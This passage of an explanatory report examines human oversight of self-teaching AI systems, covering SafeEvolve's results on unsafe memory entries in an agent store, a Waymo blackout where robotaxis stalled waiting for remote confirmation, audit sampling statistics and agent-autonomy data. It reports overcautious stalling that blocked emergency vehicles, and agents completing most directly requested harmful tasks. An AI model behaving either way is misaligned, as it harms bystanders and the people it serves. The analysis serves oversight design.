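3. List every entry that the system wrote from those decisions, and every entry written from later decisions that used those.
4. Put all the listed entries in quarantine.
5. Have an expert recheck the decisions that someone can still change.
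6. Replay the reference cases before putting anything back.

If the system used the entry in 200 decisions, rechecking them all would take 40 hours. The desk could save time by restoring the whole store to an earlier date, but it would lose every good entry written since then.

The lists will include some entries that did no harm, because they show what the system retrieved, which may not have influenced it. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for error reproduction in their own data. In most of six settings, entries descended from a suspect entry were more often suspect, by as much as 55 percentage points. But they classed an entry as suspect solely because tasks that used it had succeeded less often, and those tasks may have been harder. They also do not report group sizes, so the result is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it.

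One suggestion is to avoid part of the problem by not saving lessons at all. An agent designed this way keeps only records of what it did and how it turned out. For each task, it decides whether to draw lessons from relevant records, and it discards those lessons afterwards. The language model Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of simulated household tasks when it discarded the lessons and 26.7% when it saved them for reuse. The gain was much smaller in other settings, down to 3.3 percentage points.

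This is consistent with evidence that self-written lessons can help. In all nine settings tested, agents that stored only lessons did better than a simple agent with no such store, but on average they did worse than agents that stored only the records. The method has a drawback for oversight: an expert would have no lasting rule to read or correct, so the desk would need to log the temporary advice along with each decision. The records can still carry an error forward, so rollback remains necessary.

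### What SafeEvolve achieved and what it cost

Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve with one agent, OpenClaw, and two methods of writing skills. They compared it with two existing security tools for that agent, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper, and with a version that managed entries by usefulness alone. Each row below covers 150 harmless tasks in new sessions, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

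| Protection | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe entry | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 (35.3%) | 32 (21.3%) | 80 (53.3%) |
| Usefulness only | 46 (30.7%) | 12 (8.0%) | 108 (72.0%) |
| ClawKeeper | 38 (25.3%) | 11 (7.3%) | 89 (59.3%) |
| SecureClaw | 37 (24.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 90 (60.0%) |
| SafeEvolve | 13 (8.7%) | 6 (4.0%) | 61 (40.7%) |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 (11.3%) | 8 (5.3%) | 78 (52.0%) |

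SafeEvolve prevented 26 of the 32 harmful results but reduced the number of completed tasks by 19. SafeEvolve-UP prevented 24 and reduced completed tasks by only two, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

The comparison with SecureClaw favours SafeEvolve less than the headline figures do. With SecureClaw, the agent completed 29 more tasks than with SafeEvolve and caused only one more harmful result, a difference that could easily be chance. SafeEvolve's clear advantage is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe entries, which matters if the organisation later connects the same store to another agent without SecureClaw's protection.

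Managing entries by usefulness alone cut harmful results from 32 to 12 and produced the most completed work. Evidently, some of the unsafe entries were also not very useful. A desk with no budget for safety checks could start with this method, though 12 harmful results in 150 tasks would still be far too many for that desk.

Mao and colleagues also removed SafeEvolve's parts one at a time. Without the step that deletes unsafe passages, 11 tasks ended in harm instead of six. Without the rule that retires unsafe entries, eight ended in harm, but the agent completed 91 tasks instead of 61. The rule therefore reduced completed tasks by 30 and harmful ones by perhaps two. It acts quickly, retiring an entry after two harmful uses or at a risk score of 0.6. Retiring entries would be less of a problem at the desk, because an expert could take a case whose entry had been retired.

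SafeEvolve did not make the agent much safer when someone directly asked it for something harmful. During learning, the agent completed 66.0% of the harmful tasks with SafeEvolve and 70.4% without it. Checks on what the agent stores limit what carries over to later work, so organisations need other protection against the harmful requests themselves.

### Which entries a person should approve

Approving every entry would bring back much of the work that self-teaching was meant to remove. With the detector at its middle setting, reviewing the desk's 830 new entries a month would take 166 hours, as long as answering 830 questions.

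An expert should see an entry first when a mistake would be serious, widespread or unlikely to come to light.

| Entry | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Covers goods that could kill someone | An expert decides each case, and the system does not apply its own entry |
| Changes or contradicts an expert's entry | An expert approves it before use |
| Removes a check or lets the system do something new | An expert approves it before use |
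| Releases a whole class of goods | An expert approves it before use |
| Releases a narrow class of low-risk goods | An expert checks a sample |
| Holds goods | An expert checks a sample |

Entries that hold goods can usually wait, because an exporter whose shipment is wrongly held will complain. Nobody complains about a wrong release.

To make each approval a real review, the expert should decide the original case before seeing the system's answer, then look for the case least like the original that the entry would still cover. For the router entry, that might be a router with a feature the original lacked.

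Suppose 150 of the month's 830 entries need approval. Reviewing them at 12 minutes each takes 30 hours. Checking a random tenth of the other 680 takes about 14 more, for a total of 44 hours, compared with 166 for checking every entry. But even if the expert finds nothing wrong in the 68 sampled entries, as many as 4% of the 680, or nearly 30 entries, could still plausibly be faulty.

Sampling decisions instead of entries means that the entries the system uses most are checked most often. If an expert rechecks a random 1% of all decisions, an entry used 200 times has an 87% chance of being checked at least once. But the first check would come, on average, only after about 100 uses, and an entry used five times has only a 5% chance of being checked.

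The desk could limit this damage by sending any unapproved entry to an expert after its twentieth use. The system would then stop applying the entry until the expert answered. The expert should look at several of the 20 decisions as well as the entry's text, because an entry that was right for the first case may be wrong for a later one. A faulty entry could then cause at most 20 wrong decisions before review, costing $12,000 instead of $120,000.

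## Changing how often a system asks once it is running

The thresholds and approvals described so far depend on experts answering in reasonable time. A designer can plan for the usual number of questions, but that number changes once a system is in use. In December 2025, a fleet of driverless taxis sent questions faster than people could answer them.

### The San Francisco power cut

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistance agent for advice, which it may use or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents do not watch the cars continuously, so they normally get involved only when a car asks.

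On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The self-driving cars were already designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car also asked a human agent to confirm that it could cross, and waited until the agent replied.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first lights went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

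Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in its category for cars needing outside help, though it says some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. It also reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

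Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If so, the stored solution worked at most of these junctions, so they were not new cases, and many of the confirmation requests were probably false alarms. Waymo had introduced the requests early on as a precaution and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. A rule that produces a manageable number of requests from 100 cars will produce 30 times as many from 3,000.

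Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not that clear, because the software controlled when a car asked and kept it stopped until someone replied. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, attributed the trouble partly to the system's "cautious approach" to dark traffic signals.

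In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That may be enough when cars ask for help at unrelated times, but a power cut makes many cars ask at once. If Waymo had the same number on duty in December, and all 829 cars had asked at once, each agent would have had about 12 requests to handle, even with none from other cities.

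Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the need for cars there to request help. Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Company representatives told the city they had improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports they could not say how many people they had added.

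The 7,000 crossings are weaker support for this change than they appear, because they include crossings that an agent had confirmed. Those were presumably the harder ones, and cars will now make such crossings alone. Figures on how often agents told a car not to cross would be more useful, but Waymo gave none in either account of the outage.

### How a queue gets out of hand

The screening desk could have the same problem. Its system makes about five requests an hour at the detector's middle setting. Suppose two experts are on duty and each takes 12 minutes to answer a request. Together they can answer ten an hour, twice as many as they usually receive. Then a new export regulation takes effect, and the system makes 25 requests an hour for four hours.

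| Working hours since the surge began | Requests so far | Answered | Waiting | Wait for the next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6 hours |
| 8 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 4 hours |
| 12 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 2 hours |
| 16 | 160 | 160 | 0 | None |

The surge lasts four hours, but the queue takes another 12 to clear because new requests keep arriving and the experts reduce the backlog by only five an hour. With a third expert, the queue would peak at 40 requests and clear four hours after the surge ends.

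Poor handling of requests can make the delays even longer, as the legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have had to free one particular car before any of the rest could move. Answering requests in order of arrival would not prioritize that car.

The desk can also shorten the queue by answering many requests at once. Suppose 20 of the 25 requests an hour concern the new regulation. In the second hour, one expert writes a rule that covers it while the other keeps answering individual cases. The queue reaches 35, but the rule then settles about 28 of those cases, and the experts clear the remaining seven in under two hours. Waymo's blackout marking works similarly, since one decision about an area replaces many about junctions. But a mistake in the rule affects every case it settles, so the second expert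 should check it before the desk applies it.

The experts have to know about the surge before they can respond. An alarm set at 12 requests in one clock hour would go off by chance about once a month. In this surge it would go off after half an hour, when only about seven cases were waiting.

### What to do with a case while it waits

A system that asks a question and gets no answer can stop, take a cautious action that does not depend on the answer, or proceed on its best guess.

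| Fallback | At the desk | At a dark junction | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Leave the shipment undecided | Stand still | Delay does little harm |
| Take a cautious action | Send the shipment for inspection | Pull over, out of the traffic | The system can carry out the action safely without help |
| Proceed | Release the shipment | Cross as at a four-way stop | The best guess is usually right and a mistake would do little harm |

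The desk can compare the costs of proceeding without an answer, waiting for one, and inspecting the case. Of the 830 requests a month at the middle setting, 450 concern new cases, which the system would get wrong on its own. If a wrong decision costs $600, proceeding costs about $325 per request on average. If a delay costs $10 an hour and an inspection, which settles the case, costs $80, then waiting is cheapest for delays of up to eight hours and inspection is cheapest for longer ones, so proceeding is never the cheapest choice.

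The system can estimate the wait from the length of the queue and choose between waiting and inspection as soon as the case arrives. In the surge above, the longest wait was six hours, so every case should have waited. If the surge had lasted a full eight-hour day, the wait would have reached 12 hours, and the later cases should have gone to inspection. The inspectors could then become overloaded too, so the desk needs to know how many inspections they can do.

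Stopping is less likely to be safe on the road, because a stationary car can block an ambulance within minutes. Smith distinguishes between cars that keep moving safely or reach a safe state while they wait, and cars that pause in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He says the second kind arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where the car relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it doesn't.

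Several companies have designed their cars to pull off the road if they cannot reach an agent in time, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles. The report notes that this only works if the car can pull over without the agent's guidance.

A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. The same report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo that drove past a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The companies had all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report does not suggest that this agent was in a hurry, but people working through a backlog may well make more such mistakes.

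### What a clean record can justify

After a few quiet months, a manager at the desk may want the system to ask less often. An obvious test is to have an expert recheck some of the 9,170 cases a month in which the system did not ask. Suppose the expert rechecks 300 of these cases, chosen at random, and finds no errors.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds. If 1% of the unasked cases were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

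0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For a sample of 300, that is about 1%, or some 92 errors a month. In this example the desk has 50 false fits among its unasked cases, and it would draw a sample of 300 with no errors about one month in five.

The audit takes 60 hours of expert time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the expert would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error, which would take 600 hours. The desk could spread this work over ten months, but only if the goods, the regulations and the system stayed much the same.

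Whether a limit of 1% is good enough depends on the cost of an error. For ordinary goods, under the cost rule, a question pays for itself at an error rate of 2%, so the desk can reasonably leave these cases alone. For the chemical whose errors cost $60,000, the break-even rate was 0.02%. Showing that the error rate is below that would take about 15,000 cases of that chemical without an error, which is more than all the cases the desk receives in a month.

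This assumes that the expert would recognise an error. If experts caught errors only as often as the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, finding no errors in 300 cases would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 7%. The expert should therefore decide each sampled case without seeing the system's answer. The desk could also mix the samples with ordinary requests, so that the expert does not know which cases the system has already decided.

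### Sampling near the threshold

Before raising the threshold for asking, the desk needs evidence about the cases just above it, because those are the cases the system would stop asking about. An audit of the cases where the system already does not ask cannot provide that evidence, even if it finds no errors.

This evidence takes little extra work to collect, because an expert already decides the cases the system asks about. The system only has to record the answer it would have given, without showing it to the expert, and compare the two answers afterwards. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one would remove 385 questions a month, including 100 about new cases. The comparison would show that the system was wrong on about 26% of the 385. Raising the threshold would save 77 hours a month but cause 100 more errors, so the manager should not do it.

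Suppose that a year later the store has improved, and the system would have been wrong on only five of the 385, or 1.3%. That is below the break-even rate of 2%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. If the next three months gave the same result, the upper limit would drop to about 1.9%, and the desk would have a reasonable case for asking less about ordinary goods.

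Cases just below the threshold can show whether the system should ask more often. The 1,085 unasked cases a month between the middle and low thresholds include 40 of the 50 false fits. A random sample of 300 from that group would contain about 11 false fits, compared with one or two in a sample of the same size from all unasked cases.

However, the desk should not audit only the cases near the threshold. A false fit can also look completely familiar, like the router with the new encryption chip, and so fall far from the threshold. When ARIA, the payment-screening agent, had no limit on questions, its remaining errors appeared to be among the cases it had rated as high confidence. If the desk checked only 100 of the 8,085 cases furthest below the threshold and found no errors, about 240 of the 8,085 could still be wrong.

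### When the system should ask more again

The evidence for asking less goes out of date, so the desk should decide in advance which events will invalidate it. Some events should invalidate it even if no one has found an error yet.

| Event | Why earlier evidence may no longer apply | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new regulation | Answers that were right may now be wrong | Ask about the goods it covers |
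| A new model or a new way of comparing texts | The same score may no longer mean the same thing | Set the threshold again from fresh cases |
| Many new self-written entries | They may have changed how the system decides | Replay the reference cases and increase the audit |
| A sudden fall in requests | The detector may have stopped working | Check unasked cases straight away |
| More disagreement between experts and the system's recorded answers | The store may be out of date | Lower the threshold for that class of goods |

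A fall in requests for help is the easiest change to misread, because it looks like progress. The system may have learned from its experts' answers, or a software update may have made everything look familiar to it.

Errors in the monthly audit should also count, but a small sample is an unreliable guide to whether the error rate has changed. If nothing changes, a random 300 unasked cases will contain one or two errors in a typical month. If the desk lowers the threshold whenever it finds five or more, it will do so needlessly about once in three years. But if the number of false fits tripled to 150 a month, the audit would find fewer than five errors in 46% of months. Lowering the threshold at three or more errors would catch the tripling in 87% of months, but would cause a false alarm in more than one month in five when nothing had changed.

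If the desk responds to a false alarm by lowering the threshold for everything, it creates a lot of unnecessary work. Moving from the middle setting to the low one adds 217 hours of questions a month, which could itself overload the experts. The desk can limit this by asking more only about the class of goods in which the errors occurred.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed a similarly targeted restriction on Waymo in November 2026. It barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one incident, three robotaxis entered a closed section of Route 101. The restriction did not cover other roads, and Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

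Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, but the problem came back. The department therefore requires the company to show that its corrections work before the cars can return to the freeways. The desk could apply the same principle. After a serious error, it should immediately ask more often, and it should return to asking less often only when new evidence supports doing so, not just because a repair seems plausible.

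### How users give an agent more freedom

People who use agents rarely have an audit to guide them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to describe how users of the programming agent Claude Code changed their habits as they gained experience. At that time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
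|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acted without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

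That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch more errors. In the sample of interruptions Anthropic classified, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns. Longer turns also give a user more time to interrupt. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in a few months was a heavy user, who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

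It is also unclear whether users gave this freedom because they had evidence of reliability. The longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without a jump when a better model came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. Between August and December, its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is better support for intervening less, though Anthropic was assessing its own product.

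The agent also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the five most common reasons it stopped.

| Reason the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
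| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops were not about new cases in the sense used here. For example, an agent that lacks a password has to ask for it before continuing. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. A language model sorted the stops into categories, and privacy rules prevented people from checking the underlying conversations.

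Anthropic concludes that people do not need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. It also advises regulators against requiring particular forms of interaction, such as approving each action, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approvals, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its advice. The advice suits programming better than customs work, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, while an expert who steps in after a shipment has left the country is too late.

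### What developers do to keep up

Usage data cannot show what people are checking while an agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents for their jobs, most of them daily. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits before giving the agent a task;
- planning the task together with the agent;
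- watching it work;
- reviewing the result.

Half of this oversight happens before the agent acts, so counts of approvals or interruptions don't include it. For example, a developer who forbids an agent to touch the customer database reduces the risk without ever interrupting the agent.

The developers also found it hard to review agent-written code, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut saves time but limits the person's check to what the tests cover. An expert at the desk who approved every entry that passed the reference cases would be taking the same shortcut.

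Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who deliberately chose heavy users. The study is good evidence that these habits exist, but it does not show how common they are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more difficulty.

### Whether experts keep the skill to answer

Asking people less often may also make their answers worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. It builds on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in a 1983 paper. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and most needs help.

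In support, Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links sustained use of AI with weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a loss of skill. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had less brain connectivity as they wrote. They report from other studies that programmers can become "cognitively distant" from code they are supposed to review, and then struggle to fix even simple faults.

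The argument is more convincing for people who let an AI system do their own work, or who watch it and approve its output, because much of the evidence concerns them. An expert who decides each new case from the beginning is still practising, and on harder cases than average. This paper and the interview study are also not fully independent, since Samir Passi is an author of both and the paper cites the study several times. The evidence does not show how quickly an expert loses skill, so a designer cannot use it to calculate a minimum number of questions.

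Even so, the risk grows as the system asks less often. Suppose self-teaching reduced the desk's requests from 830 a month to 20. Two experts would decide ten each, or about half an hour's work a week, and the system would store any mistakes they made. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related danger in training, where feedback from people whose oversight has weakened could reinforce the problem in later models.

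They propose that organisations train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and preserve their professional skills. They also want designers to add pauses at important points, so that people have to think before approving. The desk's monthly audit could help preserve the experts' skills. Deciding 300 sampled cases without seeing the system's answers would give each of the two experts 30 hours of practice a month. Most of those cases would be familiar, so the desk should add some difficult ones from its records.

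### What outsiders can find out

To judge whether a system has enough human support, an outside assessor needs to know how often it asks for help. Suppose all 3,000 of Waymo's cars were on the road, each asked one question an hour, and each answer took a minute. On average, 50 agents would be busy, and 70 on duty would be enough on an ordinary day. If each car asked two questions an hour, Waymo would need 100.

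The true rate is not public. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report. Waymo published its count of stops during the power cut, but it says the same kind of data in its quarterly reports to the state is confidential.

Senator Markey regards frequent remote help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. That is partly right, but a low rate is not necessarily a good sign, because a car that wrongly treats a closed freeway lane as open does not ask for help. Regulators would also need to know how many errors the cars make and how long they wait for an answer on the worst days. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal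 road safety agency to investigate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says that a planned bill will include reporting requirements.

Some general rules already address systems that change after release. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, this includes watching for anomalies, guarding against overreliance, and being able to override or reverse what the system does. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later decisions. Under an amendment that *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug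 Administration lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. The screening desk could write a similar plan before it starts, stating how many clean cases allow a higher threshold and which events restart the questions.
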